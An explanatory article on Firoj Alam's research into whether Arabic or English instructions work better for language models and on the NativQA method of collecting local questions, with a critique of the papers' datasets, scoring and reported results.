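# Firoj Alam on native-language prompting and culturally grounded evaluation of language models (NativQA)

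## Who is Firoj Alam, and why does the language of a test matter?

Firoj Alam is a computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. He studies how to test language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in languages other than English, especially Arabic. He and his colleagues have compared how well models classify Arabic text when given instructions in Arabic and in English. He and a partly overlapping group also built NativQA, a method for collecting the everyday questions that people in a given place ask in their own language.

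According to *Dr. Firoj Alam*, his university profile at HBKU, he earned his first degree at BRAC University in Bangladesh in 2007 and his doctorate at the University of Trento in 2016. He joined QCRI that year and became a senior scientist in 2024. Much of his research has been on social media, where he has worked on tools for relief organisations during disasters and on detecting disinformation and propaganda. He still works in that field, and HBKU lists him as a co-lead investigator on a project about misinformation and Islamic media ethics that runs until July 2027.

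The social media work supplied much of the material for the later experiments. Alam has for years helped to organise shared tasks, contests in which research teams receive labelled texts and compete to label new ones correctly. The best known is CheckThat!, a yearly contest on fact-checking. For the experiment on instruction language in *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*, Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues (2024) used 11 Arabic datasets, at least five of which came from contests that Alam had helped to run. Four are from CheckThat! 2022 and cover whether a tweet makes a factual claim, whether the claim is worth checking, whether the tweet is harmful, and whether policymakers should pay attention to it. A fifth covers propaganda techniques. The other six deal with hate speech, offensive language, adult content, spam, subjectivity and the truth of news claims. Sorting advertisements from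 ordinary tweets shows that a model can process Arabic, but reveals very little about what it can tell a resident of Doha about living there.

Most of the papers are joint work, and the first author is often a junior colleague. Mohamed Bayan Kmainasi of Qatar University, then an intern at QCRI, is first author of the instruction-language study. Md Arid Hasan of the University of New Brunswick is first author of the main dataset paper, *NativQA* (2024). Alam is first author of the paper about the collection software, *NativQA Framework* (2025), with Hasan among his co-authors. Hunzalah Hassan Bhatti and Alam wrote *Beyond MCQ*, on Arabic dialects, with Bhatti as first author. Maram Hasanain of QCRI, who has also organised CheckThat!, co-authored the instruction-language study and the NativQA dataset paper. Shammur Absar Chowdhury, a speech specialist at QCRI, worked on both NativQA papers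 and has taught tutorials with Alam.

### Arabic and the supply of text

The word "Arabic" covers several varieties. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal language of news, schooling and politics across the Arab countries. In *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, the technical report on QCRI's own Arabic model, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that MSA is nobody's mother tongue. People grow up speaking a regional dialect, and speakers of two distant dialects may not understand each other. This is a practical problem for language models. Developers train them mainly on MSA, but users often write in dialect, according to *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models (ALLMs)* (Al-Khalifa, Durrani and colleagues, 2025). Alam is the last of four authors on this survey, written for the magazine Communications of the ACM.

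Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text exists for training models on it. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much exists. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, yet by Abbas and colleagues' figures it makes up about 0.5% of text on the web, compared with 46% for English. Some languages have an even smaller share of training data than Arabic. In their conference tutorial paper, *LLMs for Low Resource Languages in Multilingual, Multimodal and Dialectal Settings*, Alam, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) noted that the training data of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was 4.6% Arabic but only 0.02% Swahili.

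On the scale that Hasan and colleagues adopt, English is high-resource, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish are medium, Bangla and Nepali are low, and Assamese is extremely low. Arabic as a whole is therefore not low-resource in this work, but Mousi, Durrani and colleagues describe individual Arabic dialects as low-resource in *AraDiCE*, another benchmark from the group. A result on MSA news text may not carry over to Moroccan speech, let alone to Assamese.

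### LAraBench and LLMeBench

The group's first large survey of what models could do in Arabic was *LAraBench* (2024), by Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues, with Alam as last author. It compares general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the best specialised system for each of 33 language and speech processing tasks, using 61 public datasets. According to a later survey of the field, *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), LAraBench pioneered this kind of systematic testing for Arabic.

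Abdelali and colleagues tested the models in two ways that recur throughout Alam's work. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction and the item to process. In a few-shot test, it also contains a few solved examples, in this case three. The software picks examples from the training data that resemble the test item but differ from one another. Averaged over 31 test set-ups, GPT-4 scored 0.641 zero-shot and 0.675 with three examples, while the specialised systems scored 0.700. These averages combine different measures, so they are useful for little more than a rough ranking.

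Adding examples changed the scores on some individual tasks far more than it changed the average. One task was to split Arabic words into their parts, since Arabic attaches articles and pronouns to the word itself. On a set of news texts, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.252 zero-shot to 0.927 with three examples. The examples probably showed it the notation that the scoring program required, since three are hardly enough to teach Arabic grammar. On the same news source, its accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell from 0.479 to 0.367 when examples were added. GPT-4 was also weak on dialects, scoring 0.243 at naming the dialect of a tweet, where the specialised system scored 0.600.

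Newer models have long since replaced the ones that produced these scores, but LAraBench still matters to the later papers. Kmainasi and colleagues compare their own results with the specialised systems' scores they took from LAraBench. LAraBench also used English for nearly all its instructions, although the texts were in Arabic, and tried Arabic instructions on only seven datasets. It aimed for a reasonable prompt for each task without searching for the best one. The instruction-language experiment examined whether English was the right choice, which LAraBench had left open.

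These tests use LLMeBench, software that Dalvi, Hasanain and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLMeBench*. It breaks a test into four parts. One loads the dataset, another builds the prompt and cleans up the reply, a third sends the prompt to the model, and the last computes the score. A researcher can replace one part without changing the others and can write the instruction in any language, which makes it possible to compare instruction languages while keeping the tweets, model and scoring the same. The cleaning step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because models add extra words to their answers, and if the program fails to find the label inside an Arabic reply, it counts a correct answer as an error.

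### The case against translated benchmarks

Most tests of language models were first written in English. The easy way to get an Arabic test is to translate an English one, by machine or with human help. But Hasan and colleagues say translation often misses the cultural and regional detail of the target language, and they prefer questions that start with native speakers.

The main problem with translated test questions is that they can be about another culture, even when the grammar is right. Two invented questions, both in faultless Arabic, show the difference. The first is translated from English and asks, "What should I bring to a neighbour's Thanksgiving dinner?" The second comes from a resident of Doha, who asks, "What should I bring when a neighbour invites me to iftar?" (Iftar is the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan.) A model might answer the first well by drawing on what it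 learned from American websites. That answer would count towards its Arabic score without showing whether the model could help the person who asked the second.

Alam has recently made the same complaint more broadly. In *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild*, the paper for a newer tutorial, Alam, Chowdhury and Prince (2026) write that the pipelines and benchmarks for models handling text, speech and images "remain English-centric and compute-heavy". They want culturally aware evaluation and methods that a laboratory with little data and few computers can use. In the magazine survey, Al-Khalifa and colleagues list reliance on machine translation among the unsolved problems of Arabic benchmarks and ask for more authentic material.

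The objection has limits, as the group's own work shows. Al-Khalifa and colleagues accept translated text for training. They warn that it can bring in Western cultural bias, but hold that nobody could have built Arabic models with billions of parameters without it. Some test questions, such as one about the boiling point of water, also lose nothing in translation. Mousi and colleagues used machine translation to make seven datasets in MSA and dialects, had people correct the output, and added a separate set of questions about culture. Bhatti and Alam start from questions in MSA and translate them into English and several dialects.

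Translation also has the advantage of keeping the question the same. If one group writes questions in Arabic and another writes them in English, a gap in the scores may mean only that one group's questions were harder. Locally written questions are better for testing whether a model works well for people in a particular place, while translated questions are better for testing how a change of language affects its answers.

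### Instruction language, content language and place

Discussions of "testing in Arabic" often conflate three things. The instruction language is the language of the model's instructions. The content language is the language of the text it has to classify or the question it has to answer. The third is the place or culture that the question concerns. Each can change while the other two stay fixed, as the question about iftar shows.

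| What changes | Instruction | Question | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | English | Arabic | Doha |
| Instruction language | Arabic | Arabic | Doha |
| Content language | English | English | Doha |
| Place | English | Arabic | Cairo |

Kmainasi and colleagues changed the instructions but not the Arabic texts. They call a prompt "native" when the instruction and the answer labels are both in the language of the text, here Arabic, and "non-native" when both are in English. A "mixed" prompt has an Arabic instruction and English labels. "Native" refers to the language of the text, not the user's native language, so an instruction in Modern Standard Arabic would count as native for an Arabic tweet even though nobody speaks it at home.

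NativQA focuses on place, with questions from residents of particular cities. It includes English questions from Doha and Dhaka because many people there use English as a second language, and these questions are still about local life. A finding about instruction language does not settle how well a model can answer users' questions about their city. A model that answers questions about Qatar well might still respond better to English instructions.

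The phrase "cultural alignment", common in these papers, needs similar care. Hasan and colleagues introduce their work as aiming to fit models to users' cultural values as well as their contexts, but they mostly measure whether an answer agrees with a reference answer taken from a web page. Elsewhere the phrase often refers to values, as when Al-Khalifa and colleagues ask that models respect Arab cultural and religious norms. A model could give the right date for a festival and still discuss it in a way that offends the people who celebrate it.

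### How the papers score answers

Classification is easy to score because each tweet has a label to compare with the model's. The papers report accuracy (the share of correct labels) or F1 (which balances false alarms against missed cases). Free answers to everyday questions are harder to score, and Hasan and colleagues use several methods, each with its own weakness.

BLEU measures how many of the answer's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the question is when the weekend falls in Qatar, and the reference is "The weekend in Qatar falls on Friday and Saturday". A model that answers "People there have Fridays and Saturdays off" is right, but it scores zero under the standard formula because its answer shares no two-word sequence with the reference. The wrong answer "The weekend in Qatar falls on Saturday and Sunday" scores about 0.63.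 Such distortions partly average out over thousands of long answers, but a low BLEU score alone does not show that a model lacks the facts.

BERTScore is meant to fix this. A second language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the score depends on how closely the words of the answer match those of the reference. Paraphrases score higher as a result, but so do some wrong answers, since "Sunday" and "Friday" are close in meaning. Hasan and colleagues also used different scoring models for different languages, so a BERTScore of 0.84 in one language may not be better than 0.77 in another.

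The third method uses a model as judge. Hasan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference and the answer and had it award a mark from 1 to 10. A judge of this kind can accept "Fridays and Saturdays off" and reject an answer that gives the wrong weekend. But GPT-4o was also one of the four models under test, and the reliability of its marks depends on its command of the language, which is a particular worry in Assamese. For seven of the nine combinations of language and place, the team also had people rate a sample of GPT-4o's answers for accuracy and usefulness on a five-point scale.

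## Do models do better when instructed in Arabic or in English?

The models that Kmainasi and colleagues tested in 2024 classified Arabic texts better on average when the instructions were in English. This was true even of Jais, a model designed for Arabic. But the advantage was small for the strongest model, and for another it disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples.

The experiment tested three models on 11 Arabic classification tasks, using three kinds of prompt with either no examples or three, for a total of 198 runs. The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta; and Jais-13b-chat, which works in Arabic and English. To limit costs, the team drew 1,000 items from each of the larger test sets, keeping the proportions of the labels, which left 8,758 items in all. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its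 most likely words, so that a repeat run should give nearly the same answers.

### One tweet, three prompts

Kmainasi and colleagues write their prompts as formulas. Here x is the Arabic text, I is the instruction and L is the list of permitted labels, with a subscript for Arabic or English:

- Native: Iₐ + x + Lₐ
- Mixed: Iₐ + x + Lₑ
- Non-native: Iₑ + x + Lₑ

In the spam task, the model has to decide whether a tweet is an advertisement. Take an Arabic tweet offering perfume at half price. With illustrative wording, the parts around the tweet would look like this:

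| Prompt | Instruction | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Native | صنّف التغريدة التالية وأجب بالتصنيف فقط | إعلان، ليس إعلانًا |
| Mixed | صنّف التغريدة التالية وأجب بالتصنيف فقط | ad, not ad |
| Non-native | Classify the following tweet and reply with the label only | ad, not ad |

A comparison of all three can help to separate the effect of the labels from that of the instruction.

The averages matter because results on a single task can favor either language. In spam detection with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.86 with the native prompt, 0.82 with the mixed one and 0.88 with the English one. Jais scored 0.67, 0.31 and 0.74, so using English labels with an Arabic instruction cut its score by more than half. With three examples, GPT-4o did best with the mixed prompt (0.93) and worst with the English one (0.89).

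### What the tables show

The averages below come from the scores that Kmainasi and colleagues publish for each task. Like the LAraBench averages, they combine different measures, so they are only a rough guide.

| Model | Examples | Native (Arabic) | Mixed | Non-native (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Three | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Llama | None | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
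| Llama | Three | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Jais | None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Jais | Three | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Random guessing averages 0.38 on the same tasks, and the best specialised systems average 0.70. Jais with Arabic instructions therefore did no better than random guessing, and with examples it did slightly worse.

Kmainasi and colleagues conclude that English prompts do best, followed by mixed and then Arabic ones. The averages over all models and both set-ups follow that order, at 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50. But English prompts lead mixed ones only because of Jais, the weakest model in the experiment. Without Jais, the two tie at 0.59 and Arabic prompts average 0.57.

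Some of their more specific statements do not match the tables. They report that Arabic prompts were the worst for Llama both with and without examples, but with examples its Arabic and English averages are nearly equal. They also report that examples helped Jais as they helped the other models, but adding examples lowered its average for all three types of prompt. They rank mixed prompts above Arabic ones for GPT-4o and Jais even without examples, but mixed prompts did slightly worse in that set-up. They write that Jais did worst with Arabic prompts on most tasks, but this happened in only 9 of its 22 comparisons.

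A few tasks produced most of the gap between the averages. Without examples, nearly all of GPT-4o's gain from English prompts came from detecting factual claims, where English raised the score from 0.59 to 0.69, and from telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where it raised the score from 0.74 to 0.82. Arabic prompts did better on three of the other nine tasks and equally well on three more. For Jais, more than half of the gain came from detecting hate speech and judging whether news claims were true.

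Kmainasi and colleagues report no significance tests. A paired t-test on their zero-shot scores, which treats the 11 tasks as the sample, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for GPT-4o's gap between Arabic and English, 0.11 for Llama's and 0.02 for Jais's. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the language made no difference. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only Jais's gap is statistically significant.

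Another weakness is that each condition used a single wording. If the Arabic instruction for a task was clumsy, the effect of that wording would look like an effect of Arabic. *AraReasoner* (2025) compared six prompts for each task (a command, a question and a role-play, each in Arabic and in English). The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. Arabic commands gave the best results on most tasks, though English prompts did better on text generation and some linguistic analysis tasks. Role-play prompts did worst on nearly every task in both languages. The style of an instruction therefore matters as well as its language, and an experiment with one wording per language cannot separate their effects.

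### Why might English instructions help?

Kmainasi and colleagues favour training as the explanation. GPT-4o and Llama were trained mostly on English text, and even Jais's training data was 59% English. Most of the examples used to train Jais to follow instructions were also translated from English. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it, because the three models differ in size and design as well as in training data. A general advantage for English also doesn't explain why Llama did equally well in both languages once it was given examples.

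Results from Chinese models make the Jais result less surprising. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, two models with strong Chinese, on six standard benchmarks in Chinese. English instructions raised Qwen's average from 62.9 to 65.4 and Yi's from 49.3 to 56.4. Evidently, a model built for a language can still follow English instructions better. However, both models did better with Chinese instructions at summarising news, which requires them to write Chinese instead of choosing a label.

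English labels are another possible explanation, which can be tested with the mixed prompts. Without examples, switching only the labels from Arabic to English changed each model's average by about 0.01 or less, despite the large drop for Jais on spam. Switching the instruction too then added 0.02 for GPT-4o, 0.04 for Llama and 0.11 for Jais. With three examples, English labels raised Llama's average by 0.07, and an English instruction then lowered it by the same amount. Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that English labels help models trained mainly on English, but in their data this is clear only for Llama with examples.

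Failures to carry out the task probably explain much of the gap for Jais. Given examples and an Arabic prompt, it sometimes classified the examples instead of the new tweet. It also refused some requests, added explanations to its labels, and on some datasets gave most items the same label. With the Arabic prompt, it scored 0.08 zero-shot on hate speech, where guessing would have scored 0.37. A model that only had trouble understanding Arabic instructions should score close to chance, so refusals or a constant label are more likely causes of such a low score. Kmainasi and colleagues do not report failure rates by prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if only usable answers were counted.

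GPT-4o and Llama usually returned only the label, so this explanation works less well for them. Microsoft's content filter blocked 25 of 1,000 inputs to GPT-4o, too few to matter much, and the team assigned random labels to those.

In *Comparison of Multilingual and Bilingual Models for Satirical News Detection*, Abdalla, Joshi and colleagues (2024) tested the same version of Jais with labels that were in neither language, "1" for satire and "0" for serious news. Without step-by-step reasoning, the results for Arabic articles were mixed. Jais was more accurate with the Arabic prompt on one dataset (69.1% against 65.6%) and with the English prompt on the other (45.6% against 36.7%). When the team asked it to analyse each article first, it was far more accurate with the English prompt on the first dataset (79.9% against 53.9%). With the Arabic prompt, it called nearly every article in that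 dataset satire, much like the constant labels in the earlier experiment. It caught 96% of the satirical articles, but only about half of the articles it called satire were satirical, and half of the dataset was satire.

### Later tests of instruction language

The closest study to a replication on 2026 models supports the original finding. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them as sexist or not. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four models built for Arabic, including Jais-2, a successor to Jais. English prompts did better than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 combinations. English did not have the same advantage when prompts asked how many of the three annotators had called a comment sexist.

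This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment in one respect, because Bazaid and Zubiaga left unusable replies out of the scores, so the English lead cannot come from counting them as errors. But they too translated their English prompts into Arabic, and the task was again classification. With English prompts, GPT-5.6 Terra's high overall scores also hid a cultural problem. The model tended to label religious advice about modesty as sexist when the annotators did not, even after receiving their definition.

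There is less evidence from other kinds of task. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT graded best when the task description and criteria were in English and the essays, rubrics and model answers stayed in Arabic, but that comparison covered only three questions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on grammar tests, where instructions in the language under test helped most in low-resource languages. It measured that gain against the probability a model gave to each sentence without any instruction, so the gain is not simply one over English instructions.

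Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) can remove the English advantage. In *Are Dialects Better Prompters?*, Moudjari and Benamara (2025) tested 12 open models on eight Arabic datasets covering sentiment, emotion, irony and messages about floods. They wrote prompts in English, MSA and several dialects, some in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic with Latin letters and numerals. For each language they report the best model's score. Before fine-tuning, English beat MSA on four datasets, lost on three and tied on one. After fine-tuning, MSA beat English on six datasets, and dialect beat English on seven. The largest gain was on irony, where the best scores were 84.5 with an English prompt, 87.3 with MSA and 94.9 with Levantine.

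Moudjari and Benamara also say that dialect prompts significantly outperformed MSA on six datasets, but their table shows a lower score for dialect on one of the six, the flood data (67.06 against 67.57). They also took the best result from several dialect versions but had only one English version, which gave dialect more chances to score high. Even so, their results suggest that the preference for English depends on how a model was trained. The results are less useful to someone who uses a model without fine-tuning it, and models fine-tuned with one dialect lost accuracy when the prompt switched to another.

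### Translating the question is a different experiment

Studies that translate the user's text into English change the language of the content as well as the instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of the instruction language. Liu and colleagues tested English instructions alone and also tested translating the questions. On six benchmarks, in a group of lower-resource languages that included Arabic, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 40.8 to 46.0 when the instructions were in English and the questions were left in the original language. The average reached 49.6 when the model reasoned in English, and 59.0 when it reasoned about questions that Google had translated into English. Many such benchmarks were originally translated from English, so translating the questions back loses little.

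Results were less uniform for questions from real users. Liu and colleagues took requests in ten languages, not including Arabic, from a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. GPT-3.5 won more often with the original wording in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, but Llama-2-70B did better with English translations in every language. Translation also lowered the scores of Qwen and Yi on Chinese-language school exams in language and social science. Liu and colleagues conclude that the native language is better for questions that depend on culture, but this held mainly for languages the model already handled well.

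For Arabic, the effect of translating the content depends heavily on the task. In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026), models had to call software tools in response to a user's request. They did better with English requests in 350 comparisons and with Arabic requests in 10. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025), the instructions stayed in Arabic while the social media posts were in the original Arabic or in English translation. Models did better with the Arabic posts in 14 comparisons and with the English translations in 12, and they tied in 14. Part of the difference in scores came from how well the models followed instructions, so again it is hard to treat a score as a measure of understanding alone.

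### Does the result apply to cultural questions?

Bhatti and Alam relied on this finding when they used English prompts throughout their tests of Arab cultural knowledge in MSA, four dialects and English. They cite the 2024 experiment as showing that English prompts "consistently outperform native prompts in reasoning and factual tasks", even for models built for Arabic. This claim goes well beyond the evidence. None of the 11 tasks tests reasoning as such, and the closest to a factual question is whether a news claim is true. On that task, without examples, GPT-4o scored 0.68 in both languages, and Llama scored 0.43 with the Arabic prompt and 0.45 with the English one. Only Jais improved greatly with the English prompt. The tasks also didn't require a model to recall local knowledge and express it suitably, as the question about iftar does. The language of the prompt could affect both.

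Tests of cultural questions give conflicting results. In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy on culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages was 36.40% with English translations, 8.08% lower than with the originals. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), a QCRI study, found that asking in English made answers less appropriate for Arab users in five of six models. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 3.1 fell from 3.92 to 3.26 and QCRI's own Fanar 2.0 from 3.86 to 3.34. The team translated the English answers back into Arabic, then scored all the answers with a model trained on native speakers' ratings. In both studies the question itself changed language, so neither shows that an English instruction would harm the answer to an Arabic question.

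Prompting in Arabic can also make results worse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that prompting in the native language made nearly every model's answers fit local values less well, including those of models specialised in Arabic. When prompted in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. That would be a serious fault in a system meant to reflect how life differs between Arab cities such as Doha and Cairo.

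*Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which studies emotional reactions that differ between cultures, offers the closest evidence for Bhatti and Alam's choice, more direct than the spam and hate speech results. It varied the prompt language separately from the dataset language, and English prompts did better than prompts in other languages, including Arabic. However, it tested only two models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and measured accuracy, not the quality of written answers.

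Using one instruction language throughout does help Bhatti and Alam compare MSA with Egyptian or Gulf Arabic, because the instruction stays the same. The comparison between Arabic and English questions is less controlled, because only the English questions are in the same language as the instruction. For multiple-choice questions the model only has to return a letter, so the mismatch may matter little. The prompt for open questions asks for a concise answer without specifying its language. If a model answers an Arabic question in English, an automatic comparison with the Arabic reference could mark down a correct answer. Running a sample of the questions with Arabic instructions, and counting the replies in the wrong language, would show how much the instruction language affects the scores.

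## How does NativQA collect local questions, and how did models answer them?

NativQA runs residents' queries through a search engine and collects the questions and answers that appear beside the results. People then check these questions and answers by hand. On the resulting dataset, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the other three models tested, and answers in Assamese scored well below those in English and Arabic. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from missing local knowledge, because the reference answers are extracts from web pages, some of which are poor answers, and the scores do not compare well across languages.

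### From a seed query to a set of questions

Collection starts with 18 topics, including food, clothing, religion, immigration, weather and personal names. For each topic, Hasan and colleagues asked residents of a city to write 10 to 50 queries they would type into a search engine. GPT-4 then wrote ten similar queries for each one, and the software removed exact duplicates. Residents may therefore have written as few as one in eleven of the seed queries.

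For the seed query "visit Baladna Farm in Qatar", about a dairy farm north of Doha, the software searches Google with the location set to Qatar. Google's results include a box headed "People also ask", which lists questions from other users, each with a short answer and a link to its source page. For this query the box might include "Is Baladna Farm free?" and "What is there to do in Al Khor?" (both invented here). The software saves each question with its answer and link, then searches for each question in turn. A search about Al Khor, the nearest town, could bring up questions about its beaches and hotels, and by the third round the questions may no longer mention the farm.

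In simplified notation, Q is the set of queries and S the set of question-answer pairs. Each round searches for everything in Q, which produces new pairs P and related queries R, and then updates both sets:

- S ← S ∪ P
- Q ← Q ∪ R

If every search produced four new queries, one seed would grow to 125 queries after three rounds. In practice, the results increasingly overlapped, and the team stopped after three to seven rounds, depending on how quickly the collection for each place converged.

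Most of the questions in the dataset therefore came from Google rather than from the residents. Google's location setting ties them to a place, but nobody knows who first asked them. Even the guidelines for writing seed queries include "Do I need a visa to visit Qatar?" as an example, which visitors have more reason to ask than residents.

Relying on search also limits the dataset to questions answered by web pages that Google ranks highly. Knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth is likely to be missing. Since language models learn from much of the same web, they may do better on these questions than on questions about everyday life in general.

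### Checking the websites and the answers

The team first rated the reliability of the websites that the answers came from, and kept 2,080 of 3,181. Annotators spent at most five minutes on each site and looked for signs such as named authors, contact details, working links and professional design. Judging sites by their design may favour large organisations over small local sites. The guidelines also told annotators to label social media sites such as Facebook and X "Very Reliable", although the label was meant for information that needs no further checking. In an earlier version of the paper, agreement between raters, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.66 for Bangla sites, 0.53 for Arabic and only 0.37 for English.

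Annotators then checked each question and answer. They kept questions that ask for a fact and rejected those that were unclear, rested on a prejudice or asked for an opinion. They accepted "How do I find a job opportunity in Qatar?" but rejected "Is it easy to find a job in Qatar?" A question about what to bring to a neighbour's iftar might well fail, since it has no single right answer. The rule makes scoring easier but skews the dataset towards facts about places and away from customs. The examples Hasan and colleagues print include the dimensions of Qatar, the largest lake in Nepal and the area of a prayer ground in Bangladesh.

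Annotators also recorded whether each question they kept was about the specified place. They labeled "Why do Emirati men wear white robes?" a "no" for Qatar and "What is the most visited mall?" a "maybe". A question labeled "no" could still go on to the next check. These labels could have shown how local the dataset is, but neither the paper nor its appendices report what share of questions received each one.

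Finally, annotators compared the answer with the page it came from. They could correct it only with text from that page, so if the page was wrong, the reference answer would be wrong too. One question in the dataset is whether UDST, a university in Doha, offers scholarships. The reference answer is that public schools in Qatar are free for citizens. A model that answered the question correctly would lose marks because its answer didn't match the reference.

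Other reference answers go out of date. A Hindi answer gives the best hours for a ritual at the festival of Navratri "this time", meaning in one particular year, and an Assamese answer names a politician who "recently" changed parties. A model might be marked wrong for giving newer information.

### What is in MultiNativQA

The finished dataset, MultiNativQA, covers seven languages in nine combinations of language and place. The team collected 154,725 question-answer pairs and kept 63,757 after about 1,400 hours of annotation. The totals below come from QCRI's dataset page, *MultiNativQA*, and the other columns come from Hasan and colleagues. The last column shows how much annotators changed the answers, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete rewrite.

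| Language | Place | Pairs | Largest topic | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Doha | 5,129 | Names (10.6%) | 0.16 |
| English | Doha | 11,698 | General (26.5%) | 0.08 |
| Bangla | Dhaka | 9,492 | General (8.8%) | 0.17 |
| English | Dhaka | 6,530 | Religion (10.7%) | 0.09 |
| Bangla | Kolkata | 9,967 | General (9.8%) | 0.27 |
| Assamese | Assam | 1,833 | Literature (14.6%) | 0.13 |
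| Hindi | Delhi | 13,319 | Travel and plants (8.1% each) | 0.34 |
| Nepali | Kathmandu | 561 | General (19.8%) | 0.30 |
| Turkish | Istanbul | 5,228 | Names (8.7%) | 0.14 |

The Nepali data shrank the most, from 11,503 pairs to 561. Google often returned questions in Hindi or English for Nepali queries, and the team removed these with language-detection software and a manual check. The same thing happened with Assamese. So the method collected the least data in the languages where it was already scarcest, even though the algorithm doesn't depend on any particular language. English makes up 29% of the dataset and Arabic 8%.

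Annotators changed the answers by 0.17 on average, which Hasan and colleagues consider small and take as a sign that the automatic part of the method can work elsewhere with less checking. But the amount of editing varied in ways that the answers can hardly explain. In Bangla from Dhaka, annotators changed the training answers by 0.19 on average and the test answers by 0.005. The team had divided the pairs at random within each topic, so both sets should have needed about the same amount of correction. Different annotators, or different rounds of work, probably applied different standards. An earlier version of the paper had annotations only for the test sets, which fits this explanation. In Hindi, the average change to the test answers was 0.46, which makes it hard to believe that the raw extracts were nearly good enough.

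The two sets from Doha cannot show whether models answer questions about Qatar better in English than in Arabic, because they contain different questions. Names are the largest topic in the Arabic set, while more than a quarter of the English questions are "general" and food is the second-largest topic. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of facts about Nigeria, is better suited to comparing languages. Its questions are in English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, and all use the same prompt. In one condition, the question stays in its original language but models are told to answer in English. This helps to separate a lack of knowledge from an inability to express it in a given language.

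### How the models scored

Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral without giving them examples. Newer models have since replaced all four. Their average BLEU scores, which measure shared wording, were 0.230 for GPT-4o, 0.226 for Gemini, 0.186 for Llama and 0.162 for Mistral. The two commercial models scored higher than the two open ones, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini is too small to mean much.

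Scores also varied by language. With GPT-4o as judge, English answers scored about 6.1 out of 10, Arabic answers 5.12 and Assamese answers 3.50. Hasan and colleagues conclude that models perform better in languages with more digital text. The ranking fits that explanation, but several other factors also affect the scores.

The prompt was in English and named the language of the question but not the city. A model asked "What is the most visited mall?" could not know that the reference answer came from a search set to Qatar. This should lower scores most on the English sets, since a question in Nepali at least suggests Nepal. The models' advantage in English may therefore have been even larger than the scores show.

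The judge's instructions may also have affected the scores. GPT-4o was told to judge answers on depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, but the models had been told to answer concisely. A model could therefore lose marks for following its instructions and giving a short, correct answer. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so using it as the judge may have helped it against the others, but that would not explain why Assamese scored lower than English.

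Scores based on shared words are also hard to compare across languages. In Turkish and Arabic, a different ending or an attached pronoun can turn a near match into a miss. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o scores 0.300 on BLEU for Nepali questions but only 0.005 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. These scores are inconsistent, because an answer that shares almost no words with its reference cannot score 0.300 on BLEU. GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 score was also close to zero in Bangla and low in Arabic and Hindi, but it was 0.247 in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet. The ROUGE software most likely did not handle other scripts properly, so those low scores are weak evidence of how well the model answered.

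Human ratings of GPT-4o are more favourable, at least in Arabic. In samples of 100 answers, accuracy averaged 4.56 out of 5 for Arabic and 3.41 for Bangla from Bangladesh, where 4 means mostly accurate with only minor errors. Many Arabic answers were evidently right even where their wording differed from the reference. However, each answer had only one rater, so agreement between raters is unknown and small differences between languages deserve little weight.

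Some mismatches had more to do with length than with knowledge. Hasan and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes gave a short answer when the reference was long, and sometimes a long answer when the reference was short. Either difference lowers the score even if the answer is factually correct.

### Did fine-tuning teach local knowledge?

Hasan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the training part of MultiNativQA. Its answers then shared more words with the references, raising its average BLEU score from 0.107 to 0.163. They were no closer in meaning, at least by BERTScore, which is meant to measure similarity of meaning and fell from 0.598 to 0.577. Both BLEU scores are below the 0.186 that Llama averaged in the main comparison, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

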